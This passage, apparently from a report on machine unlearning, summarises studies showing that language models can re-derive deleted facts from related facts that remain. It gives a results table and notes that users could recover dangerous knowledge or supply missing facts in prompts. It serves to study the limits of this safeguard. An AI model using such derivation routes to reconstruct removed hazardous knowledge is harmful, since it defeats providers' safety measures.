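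The links between real facts are also looser than family rules. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano but knows that it has a summit crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. They had another language model judge whether the remaining facts were enough to infer the deleted one. They found that ordinary tests overestimate how much a model has unlearned, and that even related facts the model was unsure of could undermine unlearning.

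Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, measured the problem in two larger and newer models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. For each model, they chose the 100 facts about Harry Potter characters that it could derive in the most ways. They compared removing only those facts, removing those facts and all the supporting facts their search found, and removing a smaller selection called a minimum cut. The cut breaks every derivation the search found while removing as little confidently held knowledge as possible.

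The table gives their results for one unlearning method, which makes the unwanted answers less likely while also training the model on material it should keep. The first score is 0 if the supporting facts are as strong as before and 1 if every derivation has at least one broken fact. The second score is the share of nearby facts for which the model's answer stayed the same.

| Model | What the provider removes | Derivations weakened | Nearby answers unchanged |
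|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Target facts only | 0.555 | 0.948 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.947 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and the minimum cut | 0.883 | 0.891 |
| Gemma4-31B | Target facts only | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.999 | 0.196 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and the minimum cut | 0.583 | 0.844 |

The minimum cut is a good compromise for Qwen but a much weaker one for Gemma. With two simpler methods, removing all the supporting facts reduced Gemma's scores for nearby facts and for general reasoning to zero. The first score is an average over many derivations, but someone trying to recover a fact needs only one that works. The search found usable derivations for 93 per cent of Gemma's targets and 96 per cent of Qwen's, although a reference map of the facts contained some for every target. Results got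 worse with more deletions, and Qwen's average score after a minimum cut fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200.

When Wang and colleagues updated Qwen through a small set of added weights instead of changing the whole model, removing only the targets gave negative scores with three of the five methods. A negative score means that the model became more confident about the supporting facts than it was before.

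A provider could delete the statement that the patient has kidney failure but leave the one that she visits a dialysis clinic three times a week. Similarly, a prescription in block 2 of the hospitals' ledger may reveal the diagnosis that they blanked out in block 1. An auditor can look for such clues by reading the ledger's remaining entries, but can only find them in a model by querying it.

These studies also start from single facts, each stating a relation between two things. Wu and colleagues leave more complex facts and forms of reasoning to future work. A dangerous laboratory method involves many steps, and nobody has a complete list of the facts from which a capable model could reconstruct it. Even if the provider removed an essential fact, a user could supply it in the prompt.
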